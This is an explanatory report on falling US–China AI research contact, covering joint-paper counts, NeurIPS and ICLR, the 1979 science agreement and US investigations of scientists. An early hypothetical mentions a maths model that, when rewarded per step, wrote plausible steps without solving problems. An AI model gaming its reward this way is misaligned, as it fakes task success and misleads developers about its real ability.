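# The Decline of US–China AI Research Contact: Joint Papers, Conferences and Travel

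## What is research contact between American and Chinese AI scientists, and how did it grow?

The United States and China are the two largest producers of artificial intelligence research, and for about four decades their scientists worked together more and more. Chinese students earned doctorates at American universities, professors in the two countries wrote papers together, and much of the field met every year at the same few conferences. That growth stopped around the end of the 2010s. Joint work has since shrunk as a share of each country's publications, and since 2025 both governments have made it harder for their researchers to meet.

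Research contact is any direct link between American and Chinese researchers, including joint papers, meetings at conferences, visits, study and work abroad, and private conversation. It does not include learning from the other country's published work, as when an engineer in Beijing reads a Stanford paper or one in San Francisco downloads a Chinese model. Much of the argument over whether contact matters is about how far that kind of learning can replace it.

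### What passes through each channel

Written results are what authors put into a paper, such as the method, the data and the scores. Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is know-how that papers leave out and people pass on by working or talking together. Some of it is hard to put into words, like a feel for when a training run has started to go wrong. Other parts would be easy to write down, but authors have little reason to do so because reviewers mostly reward what worked.

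Suppose a team trains a language model on maths problems, rewards it for each correct final answer, and publishes the recipe. The paper gives the reward rule, the number of problems, the model's size and the final test score. Over dinner, a team member mentions that they first spent four months rewarding each intermediate step, which produced a model that wrote plausible steps without solving the problems. Two later runs also collapsed, which the team fixed by removing the easiest third of the problems. A rival who reads the paper but misses the dinner may well repeat those four months of work.

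Something similar holds for safety. A developer can publish the results of its pre-release tests of a model, but information about who in the company could have stopped the release, and whether anyone tried, tends to pass between colleagues in conversation.

A joint paper is the public result of months of messages, shared code and failed experiments. For counting purposes, it has at least one author at a US institution and at least one at a Chinese institution, whatever their nationality. A paper by two Chinese citizens therefore counts if one is at Stanford and the other is at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Joint papers are the easiest kind of contact to count, but the count misses some of the closest contact. It excludes papers that a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford writes with an American supervisor there, even though the two may talk every day for five years.

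Study and work abroad probably carry the most tacit knowledge because they last longest. A visitor who comes for a week learns less, but still sees how many people work on a problem, what machines they have and what they argue about. Conversations at conferences are even shorter, but there are far more of them.

Track II dialogues are talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. Participants exchange views on risk and policy more than research results. According to ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), an article from a Chinese state news service, recent Track II talks have covered drones, urban air mobility and the governance of AI safety. The two governments also hold separate, official talks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September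 2026, they agreed to set up a China–US AI Dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. These official talks may help researchers to meet, but do not themselves bring researchers together.

### How AI conferences work

AI researchers, like most computer scientists, publish their finished work at conferences, whereas people in most sciences publish it in journals and use conferences to discuss unfinished work. One of the leading AI conferences is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. A US non-profit foundation runs this annual meeting, which began in 1987.

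In the 2026 review cycle, authors had to submit full papers by 6 May and received reviews from other researchers on 22 July, according to NeurIPS's *Dates and Deadlines* (2026). Authors, reviewers and area chairs then discussed the papers for a week, and the reviewers and area chairs continued for another week without the authors. An area chair is a researcher who oversees a batch of papers and uses the reviews to reach a verdict on each. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says this judgment largely determines the programme. Authors learned the verdict on 24 September.

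Peer review of this kind involves cooperation but little contact. Reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names, even when a reviewer in Shanghai helps decide whether to accept a paper from Boston.

Contact begins when researchers present their papers at conferences. The 2025 NeurIPS meeting had 21,575 submissions, 5,290 accepted papers and 21,921 technical reviewers, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). The International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading conference, is about as big, with 5,355 acceptances from 19,525 valid submissions (ICLR, 2026). Only 87 of the NeurIPS presentations were talks. Papers are usually presented as posters, with an author standing beside a board and explaining the work to anyone who stops. Visitors tend to ask about what the paper leaves open, such as whether the method works without its second stage or how many attempts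 it took. The 2025 meeting also had 63 workshops, smaller sessions on a single topic that the organisers describe as a less formal setting for exchanging ideas.

However, researchers with papers at the same conference may not meet. NeurIPS 2026 has its main site in Sydney and satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris, and an author who presents in Atlanta will not meet one who presents in Sydney. The number of Chinese papers at a conference is therefore a poor guide to how many Chinese researchers Americans met there.

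Conferences outrank journals in this field partly because they are faster. A NeurIPS author gets a decision in less than five months, on a date known in advance, while journals review on a rolling schedule and can take much longer. The organisers keep to the timetable even when this is somewhat unfair to authors. When some authors complained that they could not answer objections an area chair had raised late, the program chairs replied in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that allowing it would add weeks to reviewing and derail conference planning. The other reason is that conferences bring papers more attention. NeurIPS (2026) has a "Journal Track" where researchers present 88 papers already accepted by journals to make them more visible, whereas in most fields work is presented at a conference first and published in a journal later.

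Chinese researchers also have a career reason to publish at NeurIPS, and two Chinese bodies influence it. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computer scientists, grades conferences and journals, and universities use the grades to assess staff. The online conference directory myhuiban lists NeurIPS in CCF's class A in its entry *NeurIPS 2026*. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella organisation for China's scientific societies, including CCF, influences how researchers get funding and recognition. Either body can change how much a NeurIPS paper helps its author's career in China without any American involvement.

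Two US government lists affect who may take part in what. The Treasury Department keeps the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, and US persons, including a US foundation that runs a conference, generally may not deal with anyone on it. The Commerce Department's Entity List is narrower in effect. Exporting controlled goods and technology to the organisations on it requires a licence. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, but being listed does not by itself stop a company's researchers from publishing at an American conference. The two sets of rules are easy to confuse. NeurIPS (2026) apologised this year for a handbook that linked to a government sanctions tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow.

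### From the 1979 agreement to the peak

On 31 January 1979, weeks after the United States and the People's Republic established diplomatic relations, Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. It was the first major agreement between the two governments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as part of an American strategy to build ties with China to counter the Soviet Union; in the 1980s and 1990s the aim shifted towards drawing China into the global system. The agreement lists activities that closely match the channels above: exchanges of scientists, scholars and students, exchanges of information, joint projects, and conferences.

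The agreement came to include about 30 protocols between government agencies and 40 sub-agreements. They cover agriculture, health, energy, fusion, earth science and other fields, but the briefing does not list AI among the main areas. Contact in AI grew mostly through universities and companies, with the agreement serving as a general sign of government approval.

Much of the contact came through graduate study. The Congressional Research Service credits the agreement with providing the framework for Chinese students and scholars to study in the United States, and calls their study there central to China's scientific advance. In 2023 the United States still had an estimated 124,350 Chinese graduate students across all subjects, a quarter of its international graduate students. The reported number of American students in China was 469. If long stays are the best way to pass on tacit knowledge,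 the exchange has been very uneven, since many Chinese researchers know first-hand how American laboratories work and few Americans have that knowledge of Chinese ones.

Joint papers increased as scientists moved between the two countries. *The Role of Chinese-American Scientists in China-US Scientific Collaboration* (2014) counts 3,160 joint papers across all sciences in 2001 and 15,359 in 2010. By 2010, more than two in five of China's internationally co-authored papers had an American partner. China became the United States' largest research partner in 2011 according to *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science* (2014), but in 2015 according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

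The year of the peak is also uncertain, by a couple of years. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, which argues for keeping scientific ties, describes double-digit annual growth from 2005 to 2017 and, using National Science Foundation figures, a high of about 55,000 joint papers in 2017. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) shows joint papers rising until 2019. The counts of 15,359 and 55,000 can't be compared directly, but the sources agree that joint papers rose steeply for years and that the rise ended in the late 2010s.

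AI followed a similar course, but its growth ended slightly later. The number of joint AI publications grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, according to Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, which *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites. In 2021 the number rose by only 2.1%, the smallest increase since 2010. It had flattened but not yet dropped, and whether that looks like a decline depends on the total it is compared with. The NeurIPS conference also grew, from 1,354 participants in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019, which gave attendees more people to meet.

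Chinese researchers have often led joint projects as well as learned from American colleagues. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) finds that Chinese researchers have been first authors on more than half of the joint AI papers since 2000, and on over 75% in the years after 2018. The first author is usually the person who led the work, but not always the one who set its direction, since a doctoral student may be listed first and the supervisor last. The same study concludes that China's growth in AI came mainly from its own investment and effort, and secondarily from learning from abroad.

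### What is left of the 1979 agreement

The agreement is still in force, in a smaller form. Renewal had already become difficult in 2017. The agreement expired on 26 October that year, and the two sides took until the end of January 2018 to sign a backdated six-month extension, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018). A longer extension followed that June. In 2023 the governments again used six-month extensions while they negotiated, and on 27 August 2024 the agreement lapsed. They signed a new protocol on 13 December. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) gives the term as five years from the August lapse, so it runs until August 2029.

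Earlier versions of the agreement covered cooperation between universities and students as well as between government agencies, but according to CSIS the new one covers only government-to-government work in the hard sciences. American negotiators also obtained an annex on sharing data and a clause saying that neither side should arbitrarily detain visiting scientists or place them under an exit ban, which forbids a person to leave the country. McKenzie (2024), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics, adds that the agreement now covers only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI.

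AI researchers lose little directly, because so little of their joint work ever ran through government agencies. The indirect loss is harder to judge. According to CSIS, the US government regarded the old agreement as a rule for its own agencies, while the Chinese government read it as support for scientific cooperation in general. A Chinese university that once treated the agreement as political cover for an American partnership may now have less, though CSIS considers it unclear whether the change will affect any actual work.

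Even the smaller version of the agreement has opponents in Congress. In 2026 two Republican chairmen asked the State Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office to examine how well the department tracks sub-agreements with China. They complain in the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Timmons Further Investigate National Security Risks* that each agency decides for itself which sub-agreements to report.

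An agreement of this kind can stay in force even if the people it was meant to bring together stop meeting, so its survival is weak evidence of contact between AI researchers. Joint papers, conference attendance and travel are better evidence. How much contact have American and Chinese AI researchers lost since the late 2010s? How does that loss affect each country's understanding of what the other's AI systems can do and how the other's developers keep them safe?

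## How far has joint publication fallen?

Across all sciences, American and Chinese researchers publish about a fifth fewer joint papers a year than they did in the late 2010s. As a share of China's output, joint papers have fallen further, by roughly 60%. The number of joint AI papers was still rising slowly in 2021, and no later count is reliable enough to show whether it has fallen since.

The first two figures describe the same papers. They differ because the second is joint papers as a share of a total that has more than doubled.

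### How the measure decides the answer

Suppose that the United States and China each publish 100,000 papers in one year, and that 10,000 of them are joint. The next year the United States publishes 110,000 papers, China publishes 200,000, and 12,000 are joint. The number of joint papers has grown by 20%, and their share of US papers has risen from 10% to about 11%, but their share of Chinese papers has fallen from 10% to 6%.

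| Measure | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of joint papers | 10,000 | 12,000 | up 20% |
| Joint share of US papers | 10% | 10.9% | up 0.9 percentage points |
| Joint share of Chinese papers | 10% | 6% | down 4 percentage points |
| Salton's index | 0.100 | 0.081 | down 19% |

Salton's index divides the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' totals (the square root of their product). In year two that is 12,000 divided by √(110,000 × 200,000), or about 148,000, which gives 0.081. The index treats the two countries alike and gives a single number for the pair. It falls whenever joint papers grow more slowly than the geometric mean, so it can fall even when more people are working together than ever.

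All four rows are correct, but they suit different questions. The number of joint papers indicates how many Americans have a Chinese co-author, while the joint share of Chinese papers indicates how much of China's research an American has worked on. In the example, that share falls from a tenth to about a seventeenth even though the number of joint papers rises.

The third row is also easy to misread. A drop from 10% to 6% is a fall of 4 percentage points, or 40% of the starting share. News reports often describe the 4-point fall as "fell by 4%", which makes a large change look trivial.

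### Full and fractional counting

The totals depend on how joint papers are counted. If a paper has three authors in Boston and one in Beijing, full counting gives each country one whole paper. Fractional counting credits each country with its share of the authors, so the United States gets 0.75 of a paper and China gets 0.25. The US government's statisticians use fractional counting, as NCSES's *S&E publications, by selected country and rest of world* (2026) explains.

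Full counting credits some papers twice. In year one of the example, it gives the two countries 200,000 papers between them, but only 190,000 different papers exist. For AI, Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* counts a joint paper for both countries and finds that China's share of AI papers in 2025 was about twice that of the United States. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses fractional counting and finds that China's share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025. Both show that Chinese AI research has grown very large, but because they count joint papers differently, one country's share from the first source can't be compared with the other's from the second.

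Researchers can also count joint papers fractionally, as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, does in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. Under its weighting, a paper by one American and one Chinese author adds more to the US–China total than a paper by the same two people with three Germans. This makes sense because two people who write a paper by themselves have almost certainly worked together closely, while two people on a fifty-author paper may never have spoken. However, the weighted total can fall simply because teams add members from third countries, which is happening. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science database, reports in its summary *Global research collaboration is changing* that papers with only one partner country still make up 61% of American and 72% of Chinese international work, but both shares are declining.

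### Joint papers in AI

The long growth in joint US–China AI papers had almost stopped by 2021. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI counted 9,660 that year, compared with 3,560 for the next most productive pair, the United States and the United Kingdom. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021. Japanese government analysts had just reported that joint papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, so AI seemed to be an exception. ETO cautioned that its data and the Japanese data came from different sources and might not be comparable.

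Ten-year totals and rankings can hide a recent fall in joint publication, though some commentators have used figures of this kind to argue that there has been no split. *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (The National, 2025) points out that the two countries' researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair. That total would still be very large if joint work had halved in the last two years. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports an analysis by the research technology company Digital Science, using data up to 2024, in which China was the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. But starting from Stanford HAI's 2021 figures, joint US–China papers could fall by more than 60% before Britain became America's leading partner.

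The largest recent study of AI alone does find a turn. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), writing in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, analysed 1.4 million AI publications from the Web of Science for the years 2000 to 2025. They treated countries as points in a network and joint papers as the links between them, and divided the period into four phases:

- a Western-led network with a single centre, from 2000 to 2009
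- China's rise as a second centre, from 2010 to 2016
- peak collaboration under growing political strain, from 2017 to 2021
- "strategic bifurcation", from 2022 to 2025.

They also found that China publishes more papers, while the United States keeps more influence over the network's structure. Like the ETO and Stanford figures, the phases put the end of growth at around 2021. But they don't measure the size of the fall. A network may split into two camps because the link between their centres weakens, or because each centre's ties to other partners grow faster than that link does.

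In AI, conference papers are a better guide to joint publication than journal articles. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* covers 106,622 papers at 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024. Work between the United States and China made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration from 2020 to 2024, more than any other pair of countries. In the subfield of machine learning, the share was only about 8%.

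The study measures international work in two ways. The share of papers with authors in more than one country rose in most subfields, to 40% in computer vision. But the second measure, the proportion of all possible pairs of authors on a paper who are in different countries, peaked in most subfields between 2010 and 2014 and then declined. In machine learning, it dropped to 5% in 2020–24. The authors suspect that worsening relations between China and the United States are the main reason.

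This can't be the whole explanation, because the decline begins while joint US–China papers were still multiplying. Growing teams would account for much of the decline. If two people in different countries write a paper, 100% of its co-author pairs are international, but if a team of five has one member abroad, only four of its ten pairs are, or 40%. In the subfield the study labels "AI", the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.5 to 4.5 over the period, so the second measure would tend to fall even if the same share of papers had a foreign co-author.

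The decline in machine learning is harder to dismiss, because the share of papers with foreign co-authors also fell sharply there. This may reflect a real loss of contact with China, but it may also come partly from missing affiliations in the database, which would leave international papers with no known country. The 8% figure shows that the link between the two countries is weaker in machine learning than in other parts of AI, but it covers a single five-year period, so a comparison over time would need the same figure for earlier years.

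### The count at NeurIPS

The most recent figures come from a count of joint papers at NeurIPS that the magazine WIRED published in January 2026. WIRED found 134 joint papers among the 4,497 accepted in 2024 and 141 among the 5,290 accepted in 2025, so the joint share fell from 3.0% to 2.7% even though the number of joint papers rose.

The gap of 0.31 percentage points between the two years could be due to chance, because each year's programme depends partly on luck, such as which papers were ready in May and which reviewers they drew. If the underlying joint share was the same in both years, the best estimate of it is 2.8% (275 of 9,787 papers). For conferences of this size, the standard error of the difference is then about 0.34 percentage points. That gives a z-score of about 0.9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly one comparison out of three.

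So the drop could easily be due to chance. To be significant by the usual standard, a z-score of about 2, it would have had to be large enough that WIRED found no more than about 123 joint papers in 2025. But the result is also weak evidence that joint work is holding steady. The two counts are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of one percentage point, and a one-point fall from 3.0% would cut the joint share by a third.

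Errors in the count could matter more than chance. WIRED used an AI tool to go through the papers, and such a tool may misread an affiliation or miss one in a long author list. If it missed one joint paper in ten in 2025 and none in 2024, the true number for 2025 would be about 157, and the decline would disappear.

The 3% is also unusual in being a share of every paper at the conference, including those with no author in either country. The joint share of American or Chinese papers must be higher. If half of the 2025 papers had an author at a US institution, for example, about 5.3% of those would be joint. KrASIA, an Asian business news site, reports that Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors of accepted papers that year, ahead of Google. As Chinese institutions supply more of the conference's papers, a constant number of joint papers makes up a smaller share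 of their work there, but the 3.0% and 2.7% figures would not show that decline.

The steepest reported fall for an AI topic comes from the Quincy Institute, which used Scopus to compare the subjects of joint papers over ten years. Work on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 53.64%, and work on topic modelling, a method for sorting texts by subject, fell by 50.76%. The institute takes this as a sign that the two countries are separating in strategic fields, but the five topics that fell most also include water treatment and urban transport. The institute doesn't give the number of papers behind these percentages. AI topics also go out of fashion quickly, so two researchers who moved from applying neural networks to studying language models could add to the fall in the first topic while still publishing together.

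All this makes it risky to state a percentage for the fall in joint AI papers. It is much safer to say that they have fallen as a share of Chinese AI papers. For that share to hold steady, joint papers would have had to grow as fast as China's AI output after 2021, and no source reports growth close to that.

### The broader series, which are not about AI alone

Data on all sciences are much more extensive and consistently show a fall in joint papers. In National Science Foundation figures cited by the Quincy Institute, joint papers fell 18%, from a high of about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. The institute also presents Clarivate data showing a fall of nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024. Over the same period, joint papers between the United States and the European Union grew by 21%, and those between the United States and India nearly doubled, so the decline with China was not part of a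 general American withdrawal from joint research.

Other sources put the start of the decline later. Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023), which reports on the same series of official statistics, puts it in 2020. Clarivate, using its own database, found that joint papers fell from 2019. Research Professional News' *US-China research collaboration has dropped rapidly since 2019* cites the same year from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which also found that most of the decline was in engineering and the natural sciences. Those fields account for most joint work.

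Clarivate's report, which Library Learning Space (2025) dates to 2 December 2025, also shows that China's joint work with Western countries in general dipped in 2021 and 2022. Its work with Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom has since recovered, but its work with Canada and especially the United States has not. Joint papers between China and the European Union may soon outnumber those between China and the United States.

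*China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*, a Nature news story that appeared in Scientific American in July 2024, gives the most detailed account of the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors. It reports an analysis by Springer Nature's team in China, based on InCites, a Clarivate tool that draws on the Web of Science. The share peaked in 2018, when 26.6% of China's papers, or about 110,000, had a foreign co-author. By 2023, according to the story, it had "dropped by 7.2%". The share written with American researchers fell "by 6.4%" from its 2017 peak, more than for any other country.

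Clarivate's figures show that the fall of 7.2 is in percentage points rather than per cent, which makes it several times larger. A fall of 7.2 percentage points means that 19.4% of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2023, while a fall of 7.2 per cent would mean 24.7% did. Clarivate reports that 163,000 of China's 878,000 papers in 2024 were international, or 18.6%. This is close to 19.4%, whereas a share of 24.7% would have had to drop by about six percentage points in a year.

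The fall in the share written with Americans must also be in percentage points. China's output in InCites almost doubled between 2018 and 2023, so if that share had fallen by only 6.4% of its former level, the number of joint papers would have risen by about 70%. Clarivate's own counts show the number falling from 2019. Both falls are therefore far larger than they look in the story.

Joint papers have probably fallen much further as a share of China's output than as a share of American output. Their number went down by nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024. China's total more than doubled, from about 414,000 papers in 2018 (110,000 divided by 26.6%) to 878,000 in 2024, so the joint share of Chinese papers is about 60% below its former level. Future Campus' *US stumbles as China Strides Ahead in Research Collaboration Race* reports, from the same database, that the United States had 509,000 papers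 in 2024, and Clarivate describes American output as declining. The joint share of American papers has therefore probably fallen by no more than about a fifth.

ASPI's series comes closer to AI, but it covers more than 7 million papers across 74 technologies that the institute considers critical, and AI is only part of that. ASPI finds that weighted joint work between the United States and China peaked in 2019, though the United States remains China's largest research partner. The share of China's international collaborations in these fields that involve American scientists has fallen by more than 20 percentage points, from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter now. Because this share counts only international work, the fall reflects China's new partnerships with countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia as well as its reduced work with the United States.

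ASPI's other headline result is that collaboration intensity, its name for Salton's index with fractional counts, has dropped back towards its 2005 level. *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*, a Bloomberg article by Kan and Meghjani, reported that collaboration had fallen "to the lowest in 20 years". But the two countries write far more papers together than they did in 2005. ASPI's data set has five times as many papers for 2024 as for 2005, and China's share of output rose from 13% to nearly 40%, so Chinese output grew about fifteenfold. For the index to be the same in both years, weighted joint work must have grown about fourfold even if American output didn't grow.

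The most direct challenge to talk of a withdrawal is *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026), a draft paper by a science policy scholar at Ohio State University. Wagner uses Scopus data on China's papers with partners in all countries. China's output rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, while the share with a foreign co-author fell from 23% to 18%. Her totals imply that the number of internationally co-authored papers rose from about 140,000 to 230,000. The share fell in every field she could analyse, but only because papers without foreign co-authors grew faster. Computer science had one of the smallest declines, in the range of 3 to 6 percentage points, while psychology, nursing and other health fields fell by 8 to 24 points. From 2008 to 2022, the international share in computer science rose.

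Wagner's results seem to contradict the Quincy Institute's, which show the largest declines in sensitive fields. The difference is partly explained by Wagner's counting partners from any country. A computer scientist in Shanghai who replaces a co-author in California with one in Singapore leaves Wagner's figure unchanged but lowers every measure of US–China co-authorship. Wagner suggests that some researchers did this. A decline in percentage points also depends on the starting level, because a field in which half the papers were international has more points to lose than one in which a fifth were. Her paper is good evidence that Chinese researchers have not cut themselves off from other countries, but much weaker evidence about their collaboration with the United States.

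### Why the series disagree

Differences in coverage probably matter most for AI. Clarivate counts journal articles and reviews, which leaves out most papers from NeurIPS and similar conferences. US and Chinese researchers who publish together only at conferences could double their joint output, or stop working together, without changing Clarivate's figures. The databases also differ for science as a whole. In 2018 the share of China's papers with a foreign co-author was 26.6% in the InCites analysis, 23% in Wagner's Scopus data and 27.4% in Times Higher Education's *Is China turning away from international research collaboration?* Taking the starting point from one source and the end point from another can create or erase an apparent fall of several percentage points.

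Studies also differ in how they assign papers to a field. ASPI uses search terms to find papers on each technology. Wagner compared the titles and abstracts of about 4,000 computer science papers with authors in China from before 2018 to those of 5,000 from after it. She found that security-sensitive words were less common in the later papers, while such words became more common in computer science worldwide. Her results are preliminary. If they hold, a search for sensitive terms will miss more joint papers than it used to and will overstate the decline.

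Dual affiliations also distort the count. Databases go by the addresses on a paper, so a professor with posts at universities in Texas and Wuhan can produce a joint paper alone. An analysis for Nature found that the number of researchers who listed both an American and a Chinese affiliation fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021. Some of them gave up a post, which is a real loss of contact, but others may have only stopped listing it. In both cases joint papers disappear from the count, although no two people have stopped working together. The earlier peak was also inflated by joint papers that involved no contact between different people.

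Growth in China's research output affects all the shares but none of the counts, so the two kinds of series diverge. Jonathan Adams, chief scientist at Clarivate's Institute for Scientific Information, told Times Higher Education that China now produces so much research that potential partners abroad can't absorb it all at once. On this view, the joint share of Chinese papers would have fallen even with perfect relations between the two governments. China's growth would not explain why the number of papers with Americans fell while the number with Germans recovered.

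Some joint work produces no papers. AI companies keep much of their most valuable research private, and a company with laboratories in Seattle and Beijing may have engineers in both cities working on one model every day without publishing anything. If that company separated the two teams, no database would record the change.

Finally, papers appear long after the contact that produced them. The Quincy Institute calls publication data a lagging indicator for this reason and expects further decline. A journal article published in 2024 may rest on a visit in 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, and databases need further time to index it. Conference papers appear sooner, but even at NeurIPS in December 2025, most came from work that began before that year or early in it. Hardly any of the figures therefore reflect the restrictions the two governments have introduced since 2025.

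Nobody seems to have published a count of joint papers for 2026 yet. The NeurIPS figure will be hard to compare with earlier years. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that CAST has decided not to count papers at this year's conference as achievements when it assesses scientists. Chinese researchers therefore had a reason to send their work elsewhere before the May deadline, and some may have done so with papers they wrote with American co-authors.

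## Why has the share of joint papers fallen?

China publishes far more papers than it did in 2018, which lowers the joint share even if every US–China team keeps publishing at the same rate. American and Chinese researchers have also become warier of working together, much of it following US investigations of scientists with ties to China. Fear of being investigated seems to have spread much further than the investigations themselves. The best evidence for this comes from medicine and from science in general, and none of the main studies looks at AI alone.

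### The growth of Chinese science

The number of Chinese papers in Clarivate's database more than doubled between 2018 and 2024. If the number of joint papers had stayed the same, their share of Chinese papers would still have fallen by 53%. It actually fell by about 60%, so the growth in Chinese papers seems to explain nearly all of the decline.

But that calculation assumes that a doubling of Chinese science would bring no new work with Americans, even though it brought much new work with Europeans. In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) weighted Chinese papers by the share of their authors in each region. The American portion fell from 3.5% in 2017 to 2.4% in 2021, while the European portion was 2.4% in both years. Work with Europe kept pace with China's growth, so that growth can't explain why only the American portion fell.

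Growth matters more over a longer period. In Clarivate's data, the share of Chinese papers with any foreign co-author fell by 30% between 2018 and 2024. If the share with American co-authors had followed that general decline, it would also have fallen by 30%, but it fell by 60%. Growth therefore probably explains no more than half of the fall, and perhaps less, since the general decline includes the lost American papers. This split is rough because some Chinese researchers replaced lost American co-authors with people in other countries, which kept those countries' figures up and makes growth look less important than it was.

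### The pandemic and China's own policies

China closed its borders to Europeans as well as Americans during the pandemic, so the closure can't easily explain why only the American share fell. The decline also started too early. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) shows that joint work with China stopped growing as a share of American biomedical papers in 2019, before the first lockdown. The pandemic probably explains the dip in China's work with Germany, Britain and Australia in 2021 and 2022, which has since recovered. It may also have made the fall in the American share harder to reverse, because researchers who had stopped visiting each other had fewer chances to start new projects.

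The effect of China's own policies is harder to separate from the other causes. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that in March 2020 the Chinese government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. The Quincy Institute says political controls and strict data rules make foreign researchers hesitant to commit to working in China. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Hostile U.S.-China Relations Are Hurting Science* that the tensions are mutual and that both countries want to be self-sufficient in science.

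However, most of these policies should have put off Europeans too, but they did not reduce the European share up to 2021, so they are a poor explanation for the start of the fall. They may explain more of what has happened since, but the three main causal studies end in 2019 or 2021, which is too early to test this.

### The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) recounts that the programme's targets included universities and research institutions as well as the defence sector. Prosecutors brought 77 cases, only a small share of which involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many cases, they accused researchers of failing to disclose Chinese posts or income while they received federal grants.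 The department ended the programme in early 2022.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had begun a parallel effort three months before the China Initiative. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known inquiries involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their grants or their jobs. Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politics of health research.

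Jia and colleagues measured the effect on scientists in the United States. They compared 35,140 life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published with foreigners elsewhere but not in China. They used difference-in-differences, which tests whether the gap between two groups changes after an event. Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimated an extra fall of about 10% among the scientists with co-authors in China. The number of biomedical papers fell by only about 2%. The two groups had moved in parallel until 2018, and the gap changed from 2019.

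Citations may have dropped because these scientists did less important work or because colleagues avoided citing them, and the study can't show which. The pandemic also overlaps with two of the study's three later years. But the effect was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and in fields with more US–China work, which the pandemic alone would not obviously explain.

Most of the loss must have come from scientists who were not investigated, because the inquiries were too few to explain it. The 214 known cases equal 0.6% of the scientists in the China group. Even if all 214 had given up research, they would have had to be cited about 18 times as often as their colleagues to account for a 10% fall. Scientists at universities with publicly reported investigations also did no worse than those elsewhere.

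Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how this happened. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost completely shut down their laboratory. Others could legally have kept their Chinese partners but felt they had to choose between those partners and US grants, because any paperwork mistake might bring scrutiny. Most were reluctant to start new projects with China. Several had relied on Chinese partners for equipment or finding good students, and some had changed their research topics as a result.

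### Fewer new partnerships

Aghion and colleagues studied the same period from the Chinese side. They compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans and had no American ones. This is a good comparison because Chinese growth, Chinese policy and the pandemic affected both groups. But it can't separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH inquiries, because the study treats all the US restrictions of 2018 as a single shock.

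After 2018 the first group's papers with Americans fell by about 7% relative to the second group's papers with Europeans, and its publications with Americans in leading journals fell by about 14%. The decline was in newer partnerships. The chance of publishing with a new co-author from the favoured region was about 24% in a typical year before the shock, and it fell by roughly two percentage points for the American-linked group. The chance of publishing with an American partner of one to five years' standing fell by about as much. With partners of more than five years' standing it rose slightly, though the groups had begun to diverge on that measure before 2018. If long-established teams kept working together but fewer new ones formed, joint papers will keep falling for some years as the older partnerships end, even without further restrictions.

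The Chinese researchers found other co-authors, but on average less-cited ones. Their own citations fell by about 6% and their papers in leading journals by about 9%. The second estimate is more reliable because the two groups' citations were already diverging before the 2016 US election (p = 0.006), while the study's test detected no earlier divergence in their papers in leading journals.

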